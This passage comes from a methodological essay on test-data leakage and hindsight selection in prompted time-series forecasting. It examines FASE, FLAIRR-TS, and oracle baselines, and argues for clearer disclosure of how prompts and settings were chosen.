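Most of DSOF's gain seems to come from training on complete windows. For DLinear at 24 steps on ETTh2, this alone lowered the error from 2.269 to 1.748, while corrections from the newest values alone lowered it only to 2.199. If the same is true of prompts, a forecaster loses little by waiting until each window is complete to measure its error, but these experiments updated model weights, not prompts.

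Lau and colleagues did not rerun the old protocol, so their results do not measure how much the leak lowered errors in earlier studies. The same kind of leak can easily occur when refining prompts. If a refinement loop makes a 48-step forecast every hour and gives the refiner the full error of the previous hour's forecast, the refiner is using 47 values that are not yet known. The "recent ground truth" in FLAIRR-TS is fair feedback only if it was known when the forecast being scored was made.

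### An agent that learns which tool to use

A language model can learn from outcomes without changing its weights if its prompt includes a record of past results. In *Self-Evolving Time-Series Forecasting Agents with Episodic Memory and Online Policy Learning*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) test such a system, called FASE. For each window, its language model chooses which of six tools will make the forecast. Five are foundation models, and the sixth is a seasonal naive method that repeats the values from one season earlier.

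The prompt describes the series with up to 18 statistics, such as the strength of its trend. It also lists the ten most similar past windows in memory, with every tool's error on each, and gives a small neural network's ranking of the tools. FASE runs all six tools before the outcomes are known and records their errors afterwards, so it learns even about the tools it did not pick. It updates the memory after every window. It first trains the network after 100 completed windows and then updates it after every 25 more.

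Wang and colleagues tested FASE on 29 forecasting tasks from the GIFT-Eval benchmark. They divided each MAE by the seasonal naive method's MAE.

| Method | Normalised MAE |
|---|---|
| TiRex-2, the best single tool | 0.685 |
| Average of the five foundation models' forecasts | 0.697 |
| Agent without feedback | 0.718 |
| Agent with memory only | 0.631 |
| Agent with ranking only | 0.629 |
| FASE, with both | 0.622 |

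Without feedback, the agent did worse than if it had always used TiRex-2. With feedback, its error was 9.1% lower than TiRex-2's. This comparison favors TiRex-2, since nobody could have known beforehand that it would be the best single tool on these tasks.

FASE's advantage over the agent without feedback also grew as it processed more windows. Its average error, measured by MAE relative to a naive forecast, was 3.8% lower after 25 windows and 8.6% lower after 500. Its probabilistic forecasts, which give a range of possible values, were slightly worse overall than TiRex-2's. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the feedback, which mainly concerns errors in single-value forecasts.

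The comparison does not include a simple rule, such as always using the tool with the lowest average error so far. The results therefore show that feedback helped this agent, but not that a language model is needed to use the feedback.

FASE handles the delay soundly within a single series. It processes the windows in chronological order, and an outcome can influence only later windows. GIFT-Eval spaces the windows of a series H steps apart, so all of one window's outcomes are known when the next forecast begins.

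The time order is less secure across series. FASE finishes all the windows of one series before starting the next, and it keeps its memory between series. Wang and colleagues explain that they impose no time order across series because the benchmark has no shared clock. The memory could therefore contain December results from one series when the agent forecasts another series from the previous January.

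This matters because a series has at most 20 windows, so most of the 500 windows of experience come from other series. The memory holds errors and summary statistics, not outcomes, which limits what can leak. But if one tool did well at most solar plants in a cloudy week, its errors at the first plant could guide the choice of tool at the second for the same week.

FASE's largest gains over the best single tool were on solar data. On short forecasts of ten-minute readings, its normalised error was 0.466, compared with 0.595 for the best tool. This may have an innocent explanation, such as some tools being reliably better at certain times of day. Replaying all the series together in calendar order, with each result held back until its date, would show how much of the gain remains.

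### Choosing once on a validation window

Yin and colleagues use outcomes more simply. They choose how much noise to add to prompts based on the model's performance on a validation split of each dataset, then keep that level for the test.

This choice can greatly change the reported improvement. On ETTh2 with GPT-3.5, noise of 0.1%, 0.5%, 1%, 2% and 5% of the series' standard deviation lowered the test MAE by 1%, 3%, 7%, 21% and 2% respectively. If 5% had done best on the validation window, the correct figure to report would have been 2%, but a researcher who chose the level after seeing the test errors would report 21%.

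A reader can't tell from the final figure alone whether a setting was chosen by its validation error or its test error. Yin and colleagues report two MAEs for their method on the 96-step ETTh2 test, 0.134 in one comparison and 0.117 in another, and 0.117 is also the lowest test error of the five noise levels. This does not show leakage, since the level with the lowest validation error can also have the lowest test error. The validation error for each level would show which was used.

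A single window may also be a poor guide to the best noise level. The results above use the median of ten sampled forecasts. When Yin and colleagues took the median of 15 on the same series and test window, 2% noise went from the best of the five levels to the worst, and 0.1% became the best. Much of the ranking was therefore probably due to chance in the sampling, and a ranking from a validation window of similar length would be subject to the same chance.

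Liang and colleagues also object to a fixed validation window because a model that stops learning before the window is already out of date when the test begins. They therefore keep updating the model through the validation window. Staleness is less of a problem for prompts, because the history in the prompt can run up to the forecast origin, leaving only the choice of noise level out of date.

The two designs support different claims. A paper that chooses one configuration by validation and fixes it in advance can report that configuration's error over the period that followed. Readers can copy the configuration, but the reported error does not measure how well it would do if they kept revising it.

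When a procedure keeps learning as outcomes arrive, a paper can report its average error over that period. Readers can expect similar accuracy only if they run the whole procedure and receive feedback at a similar rate. A shop owner who copies only the final prompt, or starts FASE with an empty memory, should not expect to match the published average.

### Does "zero-shot" still fit?

Researchers disagree about what counts as zero-shot. Yin and colleagues distinguish two uses of the term. Some researchers train a model on some series and then apply it to another without further training, while others use an off-the-shelf language model and do no training. Yin and colleagues adopt the second meaning, so their comparison excludes several competing methods that involve training.

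They call their method "purely zero-shot, data-agnostic, and LLM-agnostic". "Purely zero-shot" is defensible, since choosing one of five noise levels changes no weights and involves far less fitting than training a network. "Data-agnostic" is harder to defend, because they choose the level using outcomes from the dataset being forecast, and the best level differed between datasets. They also recommend the method when data are scarce, which is when a forecaster has the least data to spare for a validation window.

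Xu and colleagues define a zero-shot forecaster as one that turns a prompt into a forecast in a single step, without tools or further searches. The definition doesn't restrict how the prompt is chosen, so a forecaster whose prompt was tuned on hundreds of past outcomes could still qualify.

FASE fits the label "zero-shot" least well. Its language model and foundation models keep their weights, but after the first few windows its prompts contain worked examples from the same task. If "zero-shot" means that no outcomes from the task have influenced the forecast, only the first forecast in each task qualifies, because the memory starts empty. More informative labels would be "no training, noise level chosen on a validation window" for Yin and colleagues' method and "no change to weights, tool choice updated after each window" for FASE.

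## Which window chose the prompt in FLAIRR-TS

FLAIRR-TS revises its own forecasting prompt in a loop that compares each forecast with the true values. If those values predate the forecasts that Jalori and colleagues report, the loop uses only past outcomes, as a working forecaster would. If they are the same values used to compute the reported errors, there is selection leakage. The preprint has passages that support each reading, and it never gives the dates of the values in the loop.

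### How the loop works

FLAIRR-TS has three parts. A retrieval step finds the two past stretches in the training data that correlate best with the latest values, and adds them to the prompt along with the values that followed each. A forecaster (Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro in the main experiments) then predicts the next H values, and a refiner, also a language model, suggests a better prompt.

Jalori and colleagues set this out as an algorithm with a single forecast origin, t. Each round has three steps:

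1. The forecaster reads the values leading up to t and forecasts the next H with the current prompt.
2. The program computes the forecast's MAE against the "recent ground truth", which the algorithm defines as the values from t to t+H. If this is the lowest MAE so far, the program saves the prompt and the forecast.
3. The refiner reads the earlier prompts with their MAEs, and either proposes a new prompt or signals that it is done.

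The loop runs for at most five rounds. If the refiner never signals a stop, the algorithm returns the prompt with the lowest MAE. The refiner should stop the loop early when the latest prompt lowers the MAE by less than 5%, and the algorithm then returns the latest prompt, even if an earlier one did better. Suppose the first three prompts have MAEs of 0.30, 0.25 and 0.27. The second prompt lowers the MAE by 17%, so the loop continues. The third raises it, so the refiner should stop the loop, and the algorithm then returns the third prompt.

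Only the second exit returns the prompt with the lowest of several errors, which is the case the optimism formula describes. The first exit is less greedy, but the refiner still wrote the returned prompt after it was given information about how earlier prompts had failed.

The refiner also receives more information than the algorithm suggests. According to its instructions, which Jalori and colleagues print in an appendix, it gets a batch of samples, each with the full prompt, the forecast and the true values. It must look for systematic errors, such as forecasts that are too high, and recommend "concrete, generalizable improvements". Another language model call condenses the advice into at most three instructions and adds them to the base prompt.

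Because the refiner is asked for general advice, it is unlikely to copy true values into the prompt. But even general advice, such as to forecast lower values, would reveal part of the answer if the program then scored the new prompt on the same batch.

### Two ways to use the same algorithm

Suppose the shop analyst runs this loop at the end of month 27, using her sales from months 25 to 27 as the recent ground truth. Reporting the returned prompt's error on months 28 to 30 would be a fair test, but reporting its error on months 25 to 27 would be leakage. The algorithm is the same in both cases because it ends when it returns a prompt and doesn't include the forecast whose error is reported.

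Several details suggest leakage. The algorithm has only one window after the origin, and the loop uses it for feedback. The formula for the reported MAE covers almost exactly the same window, from t+1 to t+H, though this is weak evidence because researchers commonly write t for any forecast origin. The algorithm also saves the best forecast along with the best prompt, and a forecast of a practice window would have no further use. But the algorithm never returns the saved forecast, so this line may be left over from an earlier draft.

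A remark about future work is harder to explain. Jalori and colleagues write that "if we had a small hold-out set", they might use it to select or weight the refiner's feedback. This suggests that they had no data kept apart from tuning. But they may have meant an additional set for judging the refiner's advice, since they make the remark while noting that they do not directly measure that advice's quality.

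Other details favour the clean reading. "Recent" is an odd word for values that lie in the future when the forecast is made. The list of settings includes three "validation samples" per round, the only place where Jalori and colleagues say what kind of data the loop uses. Three samples also don't fit the algorithm's single window, so the algorithm is probably a simplified version of what they ran. And the loop returns a prompt, which is mainly useful for forecasting other values later.

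The phrase "test-time prompt optimization", which Jalori and colleagues use for their method, supports neither reading. In machine learning, "test time" usually means when a model is in use rather than in training, and does not imply tuning on test data.

The phrase "validation samples" is the most direct evidence, and it makes it somewhat more likely that the prompt was chosen without using its error on the values being forecast. But the phrase doesn't show where in the series the samples came from.

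In their August 2026 survey, Xu and colleagues call the refinement in FLAIRR-TS "validation-driven", but the term adds little. They explain in the same passage that the correct answer is unavailable while a forecasting agent works, so validation can reject malformed output or inconsistent reasoning but can't verify the forecast. A loop that computes MAE does have the correct answers for some window, but they don't say which one.

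### What the published record adds

The paper appeared in the Findings of EMNLP 2025, a language-processing conference. Jalori, Verma and Arik also filled in a standard form about their methods, the *Responsible NLP Checklist*. In answer to a question about data splits, they point to their sections on experiments and datasets and add that "we do not do any training to use train/test/dev splits" ("dev" means validation). This is hard to reconcile with the preprint, where retrieval searches "the entire training split" and they discuss a test set. The answer also implies that only training needs splits, although choosing a prompt needs a validation window just as much.

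The checklist cites a Section H on risks, but the preprint's appendices end at G, so the published paper may contain details that the preprint lacks. Jalori and colleagues posted the preprint in August 2025 and have not revised it. Neither the preprint's record nor their publication page links to code that readers could run to find out which windows the loop used.

### The results, with the doubt attached

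The main baseline is a fixed prompt. In *LSTPrompt*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2024) use a single template to instruct the model to split the horizon into a short-term and a long-term part, forecast each in its own way, and "take a deep breath" after a set number of steps. Only the dataset name and the number of steps between breaths change between tasks, and Liu and colleagues recommend setting that number by the calendar, for instance five for daily stock prices. LSTPrompt therefore needs no outcomes from the series it forecasts.

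Jalori and colleagues ran LSTPrompt on Gemini and reported these MAEs on standardised data for the longer horizons. ETTh1 is a companion to the ETTh2 transformer data, and Traffic records road use in California. The last column gives the lowest error among the other methods they compared, most of which involve training.

| Dataset and horizon | LSTPrompt | FLAIRR-TS | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|
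| ETTh1, 96 steps | 0.15 | 0.101 | 0.36 |
| ETTh1, 192 steps | 0.22 | 0.246 | 0.39 |
| Traffic, 96 steps | 0.32 | 0.145 | 0.25 |
| Traffic, 192 steps | 0.31 | 0.326 | 0.25 |

At 96 steps, FLAIRR-TS's error was 33% lower than LSTPrompt's on ETTh1 and 55% lower on Traffic. At 192 steps, its error was 12% higher on ETTh1 and 5% higher on Traffic. It also beat LSTPrompt in all eight tests on flu cases and Chicago weather. The losses at 192 steps are slight evidence against leakage, since a loop with access to the true values should usually beat a fixed prompt. But leakage could still have occurred, because a refiner restricted to three general instructions might not be able to convey much about 192 values.

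Suppose the five prompts in a loop are all exactly as good as LSTPrompt, and the loop returns the one with the lowest error on the test window. By the optimism formula, luck alone would produce the 33% gain if the part of the noise that differs between prompts had a standard deviation of about 28% of the average error. That is plausible for a single window but not for an average over many independent windows, unless the loop ran separately for each one. The preprint doesn't give the number of test windows, but it mentions that refinement adds several model calls "per forecast", which suggests that the loop ran separately for each forecast.

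Each reported figure is the median of five runs, which reduces the effect of the language model's randomness but can't remove a bias that all five runs share. If every run tuned its prompt on the test window, all five errors would tend to be too low, and so would their median. Jalori and colleagues explain in the checklist that they had too few runs for meaningful error bars.

For flu and weather, FLAIRR-TS also uses test dates after Gemini's training cut-off. This prevents the model from recalling the outcomes, but if the loop measured error on the test window, the refiner would still have received them. ETTh1, however, has been public since at least 2021, so Gemini may have trained on it, although LSTPrompt would have had the same advantage.

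The flu test must also have been very small. Jalori and colleagues say they test on 2025 data, but their weekly flu series ends in April 2025, so at most 17 of its values fall in that year. Only six 12-week windows fit into 17 weeks, and they overlap heavily. Forecasts of 20 and 24 weeks don't fit at all, yet the preprint reports errors for both without explaining how. The largest gain over LSTPrompt in the flu tests is at 24 weeks, with an MAE of 0.724 against 1.55. With so few separate windows, choosing a prompt even once could make the error look much too low.

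The trained models in the comparison may also have been tested on different windows. The ETTh1 errors for three of them (Informer, FEDformer and PatchTST) are the same, to the last digit, as those Liu and colleagues had published, so Jalori and colleagues probably copied them. Liu and colleagues had tested on the last 20% of each series. Their own prompt had errors of 0.32 and 0.36 on ETTh1 with GPT-4, compared with 0.15 and 0.22 when Jalori and colleagues later ran it with Gemini. Gemini may be a better forecaster, or the later test may have used easier windows, in which case the copied errors would not be comparable with the new ones.

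LSTPrompt may also be a weak baseline. Zhang, Pan and colleagues (2026) tested it on ten datasets in *AlphaCast*, and its MAE was higher than a seasonal naive forecast's on all ten. Jalori and colleagues report no naive forecast.

The doubt about the refinement loop doesn't apply to the gain from retrieval in FLAIRR-TS, because retrieval takes its examples from the training data. On ETTm2, another electricity transformer series, Jalori and colleagues compared a simple prompt with versions that added retrieval and refinement. Retrieval lowered the error, and combining it with refinement gave the lowest error for all three language models they tried.

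### The hand-edited strategy prompts

Jalori and colleagues also report results for what they call architected strategy prompts, which they made by hand-editing the best FLAIRR-TS prompts to add instructions for a particular style of reasoning. Some are conventional, such as one that has the model split the series into trend, season and remainder, forecast each and add the forecasts together. Others are playful. One has the model act as if it is running a game of Dungeons & Dragons in which the series records the party's hit points, and forecast the next turns assuming "no boss fights". Another has it write a haiku about the upcoming pattern before giving the numbers.

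The appendix prints 11 such prompts and the main text names at least two more, but the results give only one figure per dataset and horizon for each of two models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2 Flash. The preprint doesn't identify the prompt behind each figure or explain how the authors chose it. They might have picked one prompt in advance, picked one per dataset on earlier data, averaged over all the prompts, or reported the lowest test error in each case. If they reported the lowest test error among ten equally good prompts, each figure would be too low by about one and a half standard deviations of the noise that differs between prompts.

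The results fit this last possibility but don't establish it. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the strategy prompts had a lower error than FLAIRR-TS in all 12 reported tests. In three of them the margin was only about 0.002: 0.143 against 0.145 and 0.324 against 0.326 on Traffic, and 0.722 against 0.724 on flu. Prompts fixed in advance would probably have had a higher error than FLAIRR-TS in at least one of these three tests. Picking the prompt with the lowest error out of many would almost always beat FLAIRR-TS, especially if some of the candidates differed only slightly from the prompts that FLAIRR-TS had already found. But careful editing could also have made every prompt a little better.

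Jalori and colleagues say these prompts are meant to explore "the upper bounds for performance". The lowest test error among many prompts could reasonably serve as such a bound, but it would not estimate how well someone would forecast with these prompts. The results table lists it beside the errors of ordinary methods without noting this difference.

The summary of the results makes this harder to judge. Jalori and colleagues write that FLAIRR-TS and the strategy prompts consistently beat LSTPrompt on all datasets, but FLAIRR-TS alone lost to LSTPrompt in two of the 12 tests. The claim holds only if we take the best of three results in each test (one from FLAIRR-TS and one from the strategy prompts on each of two models), which is another choice made after seeing the test errors.

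FLAIRR-TS also claims to beat all competing models in 14 of 20 scenarios. Its tables cover only 12, and it wins 11 of those if the best of the three figures counts. That would leave three wins in the other eight scenarios. The missing scenarios are probably ETTh2, ETTm1, ETTm2 and household electricity at two horizons each, since the paper lists these four datasets among its experiments but omits them from the tables.

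### Where other systems get their feedback

Other forecasting systems with similar loops are clearer about which data supplied the feedback. *TimeXL* (Jiang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) uses a time series and accompanying text to predict categories, such as whether it will rain in New York in the next 24 hours. One language model compares the predictions with the true outcomes and writes a critique, which another uses to rewrite the text. This is at least as risky as the loop in FLAIRR-TS, because the first model is given the true outcomes.

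Jiang and colleagues divide each dataset 6:2:2 into training, validation and test data, and all three parts appear in their algorithm. They keep the critique that works best on the validation data and apply it unchanged to the text in the test data. They also use validation data to set the weight that combines the language model's prediction with a neural network's. One line of the algorithm appears to train the network on validation data as well, which could make the validation scores too good but would not affect the test data.

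AlphaCast avoids the problem differently, by using no outcomes from the forecast period in its feedback. Its reviewing agent checks whether a forecast is plausible and agrees with the available evidence. In one river-flow forecast, the peaks arrive almost at the same moment as the rain. The agent moves them later, since rain takes time to reach a river.

Zhang and colleagues also state that information about the forecast period enters the prompt only if it was "released no later than the forecast origin". The system still uses past outcomes, through a library of earlier cases that records the model that best forecast each case from only the data before it. The review seems to help even without outcomes. Removing it raised the MAE on solar power data from 1.84 to 3.39, worse than the 2.67 from using the case library's forecast unchanged.

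Wang, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *From News to Forecast*, fine-tune a language model to forecast from past values and news. One agent selects the news, and a second examines the forecast errors, looks for relevant stories that the first one missed, and revises the selection rules. In their overview of the system, they say only that differences between predictions and ground truth trigger this review, which is as ambiguous as the wording in FLAIRR-TS. They resolve the ambiguity in a later caption, where they specify that the agent evaluates predictions on "validation sets". That is hardly more detailed than "validation samples", but they released their code and data, so readers can check.

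If the clean reading is correct, and Jalori and colleagues chose the strategy prompts in the same way, they could have removed the doubt by adding one sentence to their methods section: "For every forecast we report, we chose the prompt, whether refined or hand-edited, using only values observed before the forecast origin, and we used the H values after the origin only to score the forecast."

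## The case for reporting the best prompt in hindsight

Jalori and colleagues presented their strategy prompts as a way to explore upper bounds on performance, and an upper bound is worth knowing if it is labelled as one. Hindsight selection, or oracle selection, picks the configuration that turned out best on the test window. Its error limits how much anyone could have gained by choosing better. The analyst's best prompt had an error of 3 units, against an expected 5.8 for a random pick, so perfect selection could have reduced her expected error by 2.8 units. If the best prompt's error had been 5.5, she would have done better to write new prompts than to look for a better way to choose among the ones she had.

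*What Entropy-Based View Selection Cannot See* (2026) makes the same argument about models that classify a picture from several views of it. Other gains can be measured as a share of the gain from an oracle that picks views using the correct label, even though the oracle "is not a method". Without the oracle, the paper could not have calculated that one selection score captured only 4.5% of the available improvement.

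### The oracle prompt

Yang, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Probability-based Prompt Selection Through Unified Evaluation and Analysis*, measure prompt selection in this way. They prepared 100 prompts for each of 13 language tasks, such as sorting news stories by topic. They then compared methods that choose a prompt from the model's output probabilities, without seeing any correct answers. The "optimal oracle prompt" is the one with the best score on the whole dataset. These are the average scores for one small model, OPT 2.7B:

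| How the prompt was chosen | Macro F1 | Share of the oracle's score |
|---|---|---|
| Best existing method | 0.5965 | 87.8% |
| Best new combination of existing methods | 0.6454 | 95.0% |
| Best new method with adjusted probabilities | 0.6757 | 99.4% |
| Oracle prompt, without adjustment | 0.6795 | 100% |

The 99.4% needs some care because a ceiling applies only to the candidates from which it was computed. Adjusting the probabilities changes the model's answers, so it also raises the scores of the candidate prompts. With adjustment, the best prompt scored about 0.698, and the method reached 96.9% of that.

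A selector can also get a large share of the oracle's score without doing better than chance, because a random pick gets a share too. Two of the existing methods did worse than the average over all 100 prompts. Judging a selector therefore requires that average as well as the oracle's score.

Yang and colleagues distinguish between choosing one prompt for a whole dataset and choosing one for each instance, such as a single news story. Their oracle prompt sets an upper limit only for methods that use one prompt for the whole dataset. The method that reached 95.0% chooses a prompt for each instance, so in principle it could have scored above 100%.

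An oracle that chooses the best prompt for each instance can score much higher, but much of that score can be luck. Suppose ten prompts each guess independently and at random among four possible answers. Each prompt would be right on 25% of questions on average, but the oracle would score about 94%, because that is how often at least one of the ten guesses is right.

### Perfect selection among forecasting methods

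Forecasters measured this kind of upper limit on accuracy long before they used prompts. Fildes and Petropoulos (2015), in *Simple versus complex selection rules for forecasting many time series*, applied 12 standard statistical methods to 998 monthly series, forecasting up to 18 months ahead from successive origins. They computed the average percentage error for each series and took the median over all series. The best single method had an error of 7.3%. Choosing the best method for each series in hindsight gave an error of 5.3%, which is 27% lower.

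They also tested selection rules that a working forecaster could use, on every possible pool of two to twelve methods. The median error over these 4,083 pools was 7.2% when choosing for each series the method with the lowest past error, and 7.4% when choosing one method for all series. These medians are not strictly comparable with the 5.3% for the full set of twelve, but choosing by past error on each series clearly closed only a small part of the gap.

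The size of the gap was also a poor predictor of whether a rule could close it. Perfect selection lowered the error by about 29% both on series where the methods had kept a stable ranking in the past and on the others, although past errors should be much more useful in the first group.

*Synapse* (2025) describes an oracle that picks the best of several forecasting models in hindsight at every time step. In areas such as transport, its choice changed at about half the steps, which the paper presents as strong support for switching between models. But an oracle would also switch at half the steps if it had two equally good models with independent errors, and at 80% with five. Frequent switching by the oracle is therefore weak evidence that a forecaster could know when to switch.

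### What the ceiling limits

The oracle's error is a limit for a simple reason. Write L(k) for the error of candidate k on a window, and s for the candidate that some selector picks. On every window,

min L(k) ≤ L(s)

so the same holds for averages over windows. No selector that has to use one of the candidates unchanged, and that chooses no more finely than the oracle, can have a lower average error.

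A forecaster who combines candidates can beat the best prompt in hindsight. *Think Before You Forecast* (2026) gives an example with two forecasts, −1 and 1, and a true value of 0. Each forecast has a squared error of 1, so hindsight selection can't do better than 1, but the average of the two forecasts is exactly right. Averaging also happens to work for the analyst's five prompts. Their average forecasts for the three months are 119, 130.4 and 127.2, with an MAE of 1.3, compared with 3 for the best prompt. She could have computed these averages at the end of month 24.

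The ceiling can also be far better than any forecast made in advance could achieve. In a second example from the same paper, the two forecasts are still −1 and 1, but the true value is equally likely to be either. Hindsight selection always picks the right one, so its error is 0. Nobody can know in advance which is right, so the best combination at the forecast origin is 0, with a squared error of 1. The paper concludes that an oracle's improvement does not prove "a deployable gain".

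### How much of the headroom is luck

The headroom is the gap between the hindsight figure and the error without selection. Part of it comes from differences between prompts that a selector might learn to recognise, and part from luck. In the earlier example of five equally good prompts, all of the 20% headroom from per-window selection came from luck, so no selector could have captured any of it.

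Some of the luck comes from the model's random sampling, which researchers can measure by running each candidate prompt several times. According to *The Capability Frontier* (2026), averaging each prompt over four times as many runs would halve the part of the oracle's bias that comes from sampling.

With only one run per candidate, the oracle's score may depend heavily on which run the researchers happened to keep. *When Strong Reasoners Join the Pool* (2026) had 30 runs of each language model on each problem. An oracle over three models, computed from one run of each, scored from 97.4% to 98.6%. The best single model scored 96.1%, so the apparent headroom ranged from 1.3 to 2.5 percentage points depending on the runs chosen.

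A more direct check is to choose the winner on some runs and score it on others. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) did this for an oracle that decides how many sampled answers a language model should vote among on each science problem. The apparent headroom was 14 percentage points for one model and 17 for another. Using separate runs for choosing and scoring, the paper estimates the reachable headroom at 10 to 12 points for the first model and 11 to 14 for the second.

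Much less of the apparent gain was real in *How Much Can Best-of-N Help a World Action Model?* (2026), which studies models that plan a robot's actions. An oracle that picked among 16 candidate plans after one run of each appeared to raise the success rate by 10.2 percentage points. When the oracle chose using three runs of each plan and its choice was scored on new runs, the gain was 0.9 points. Three runs are too few to choose reliably, so this understates what a good selector could achieve. With more runs, the lower bound on the real share of the apparent gain ranged from 24% to 33% across the three models tested, and the upper bound ranged from 52% to 66%.

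These checks miss another source of luck in forecasting. The analyst can rerun a prompt many times, but she has only one actual value for month 25. If sales rose that month for a reason that couldn't be predicted from the history, a prompt that tends to forecast high would beat the others in every rerun. She can find out whether it is a better prompt only by testing it on other windows.

Even when headroom isn't due to luck, a selector may be unable to use it without the right information. *When Offline Selectors Cannot Beat the Best Single Model* (2026) studies predictions of which students will drop out of online courses. In its main test, the best single model scored 0.762, and an oracle that chose a model for each prediction scored 0.825. The trained selectors all scored between 0.74 and 0.77, so they recovered essentially none of the gap.

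### Best-of-several results in forecasting benchmarks

Researchers often report the best of several settings without calling it an oracle. It is an oracle result if they chose the setting by its error on the values being forecast. Its effect on a comparison depends on which models they tried with extra settings.

Nie, Nguyen and colleagues (2022) introduced the forecasting model PatchTST in *A Time Series is Worth 64 Words*. A poor choice of history length could make competing models look weak, so they ran three of them (FEDformer, Autoformer and Informer) with six lengths each and reported the best of the six results for every combination of dataset and horizon, "to create strong baselines". They don't specify whether they chose the best result by validation or test error.

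If the lengths were chosen by test error, the reported errors of those three models are too low and PatchTST's lead over them is understated, so this use of hindsight is defensible. The defence doesn't apply to DLinear, the simple linear model, because Nie and colleagues took its errors from an earlier paper that used a single length. Anyone who copies the three models' errors into another table should also copy the explanation, because the errors may not be ordinary test results.

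Nie and colleagues also publish PatchTST's own errors at all six lengths, so readers can see how much the choice of length matters. On weekly flu data, its mean squared error averages 1.77 over all lengths and horizons. The best single length gives 1.47, and picking the best length for each horizon gives 1.43. On weather data, the longest history is best at every horizon, so choosing a length for each horizon gives the same result as using the best single length.

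*Exploring Progress in Multivariate Time Series Forecasting* (2023) presents the benchmark BasicTS+. For long-term forecasts, the paper tests models with four history lengths and reports the best performance, again without specifying which data were used to choose it. This is even-handed in that no new model gets extra tries. But if the choice was based on test error, it favours models whose errors vary most between settings, because they are more likely to have an unusually low one.

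BasicTS+ also tuned each model until it matched or beat the figure in its original paper, where there was one. Published figures are normally test errors, so checking against them probably meant looking at test results during tuning. This would favour models whose original papers reported errors that were too low.

*Position* (Brigato, Morand and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar practice in another benchmark, TFB, which tried up to eight settings per method and used the best result. Here too, it is unclear from the description which data were used to choose the best result. Some methods may also have had fewer than eight tries. If the settings were equally good and the best was chosen by test error, the reported error would be about 1.4 standard deviations too low with eight tries and about 0.6 too low with two.

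Reporting only the best of several results can hide failures. Brigato and colleagues trained each model three times with different random seeds and reported both the mean and the lowest error. On exchange rates, TimeMixer's lowest mean squared error was 1.4, but its mean was 33,705 because training sometimes failed badly. The lowest error alone would have made the model look usable.

### Equal settings and equal searches

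Tuning one model more than another can change how they compare, even when nobody looks at the test data. Brigato and colleagues first ran DLinear on weather data at 96 steps with the same default settings as the other models, and its mean squared error was 0.198. They then tried 40 combinations of settings, including the history length, and kept the one with the lowest validation loss. The error fell 15%, to 0.168. A new model with an error of 0.18 would beat DLinear with the default settings but lose to the tuned version.

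Giving every model the same settings doesn't solve this. One influential study gave all models 96 steps of history for fairness, although the DLinear paper had already reported that DLinear does poorly with fewer than 336. The TimeMixer paper compared models both ways. By mean squared error, TimeMixer won 94% of tests when all models shared the same settings and 81% after a search for each model's best settings.

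When Brigato and colleagues gave five leading models the same number of trials on 14 datasets, the models' average ranks by mean squared error ranged from 2.93 to 3.21. Five equally good models would each average 3. *There Are No Champions in Supervised Long-Term Time Series Forecasting* (Brigato, Morand and colleagues, 2026), a larger version of the study, covers eight models and again finds that small changes in the setup can overturn claims of progress.

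Some researchers already tune competing models properly and report the size of the search. *TACTiS* (2022) tried 50 random combinations of settings for every model on each dataset and chose among them using a validation window that ended before the test period. *Unified Training of Universal Time Series Forecasting Transformers* (2024) gave each of four competing neural networks 15 training runs and chose among them by validation score.

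An equal budget can be defined in more than one way. *TSPP* (2023) gives every model the same number of computing hours, so a fast model gets many more tries than a slow one. For prompts, the natural unit is probably the number of forecasts made during the search. A refinement loop that runs five rounds on three samples makes 15 forecasts, so a fair comparison would let the fixed-prompt baseline use 15 forecasts to choose among several prompts.

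### What to disclose

In *Show Your Work*, Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2019) proposed reporting how the best validation score a researcher should expect changes with the number of random trials. They called this measure expected validation performance. They found published comparisons in which a larger or smaller search would have changed the conclusion.

The analyst's five errors illustrate the idea if we treat months 25 to 27 as a validation window. The expected lowest error falls from 5.8 with one prompt to 4.6 with two different prompts, 3.9 with three, 3.4 with four and 3 with all five. (Dodge and colleagues' formula allows the same prompt to be drawn twice, so it gives slightly higher figures.) If a rival method had an error of 4, she would need to try three prompts before her expected lowest error was below it. These are validation errors, so she would still need a separate test.

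The REFORMS checklist (Kapoor, Cantrell and colleagues, 2024) is for scientists who use machine learning in their own fields. Those who follow it describe all the models they trained, how they tuned them, and how they chose which ones to report. They also justify their claim that no information from the test data entered the modelling.

Conferences on language processing have adopted some of this. In 2020, EMNLP used a checklist to ask authors for the number of search trials, the rule for choosing among them, and expected validation performance or a similar measure. The later *Responsible NLP Checklist* includes questions about the search for settings and whether a reported figure is a maximum, a mean or a single run. But authors can still give unhelpful answers, as Jalori and colleagues did about data splits. They may also not think of a prompt as a setting. Forecasting benchmarks have been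 slower to adopt these practices. Brigato and colleagues note that TSLib, a widely used benchmark, includes results from a search but omits the details of how it was done.

For a prompted forecast, readers need four facts:

- every prompt and other configuration tried, including those discarded after a quick look, and the number of runs of each;
- the dates of the outcomes that guided the choice;
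- whether there was one choice for the whole dataset or a separate one for each series, window or time step;
- the size of the search for each baseline.

The results can then fit in one row. In this invented example, a researcher tried 20 prompts and made one choice for the whole dataset:

| | Starting prompt | Mean over 20 prompts | Prompt chosen on past data | Best in hindsight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
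| MAE on the test window | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.39 | 0.34 |

The researcher wrote the starting prompt before seeing any results, and its error of 0.41 is the fair figure to compare with a baseline that had only one prompt. The mean is the error to expect from picking a prompt at random. The third figure is the accuracy the researcher can claim, and it requires a validation window before the test window. Choosing on past data lowered the error by 0.04 from the mean, out of a possible 0.09.

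The remaining 0.05 might be worth pursuing with a better selector, or it might be luck. If the third figure had been 0.43, the search would have achieved nothing, no matter how low the fourth was. The fourth figure should not be ranked against other methods' figures unless theirs were also chosen in hindsight from equally large searches.

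## How far reuse of test data has distorted results

Choosing by test error makes the reported error too low on average, by an amount that can range from negligible to large enough to invalidate the result. Two large 2019 studies of heavily reused test data found very little distortion. They remain the strongest case for not worrying much about reuse, although they cover classifiers that people tuned before AI agents could do the tuning.

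### New pictures for old classifiers

For almost ten years, researchers had tuned image classifiers on the same two collections of labelled pictures, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, often choosing settings by test accuracy. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built a new test set for each, with 2,000 images for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for ImageNet. They took pictures from the original sources and gave labellers the original instructions.

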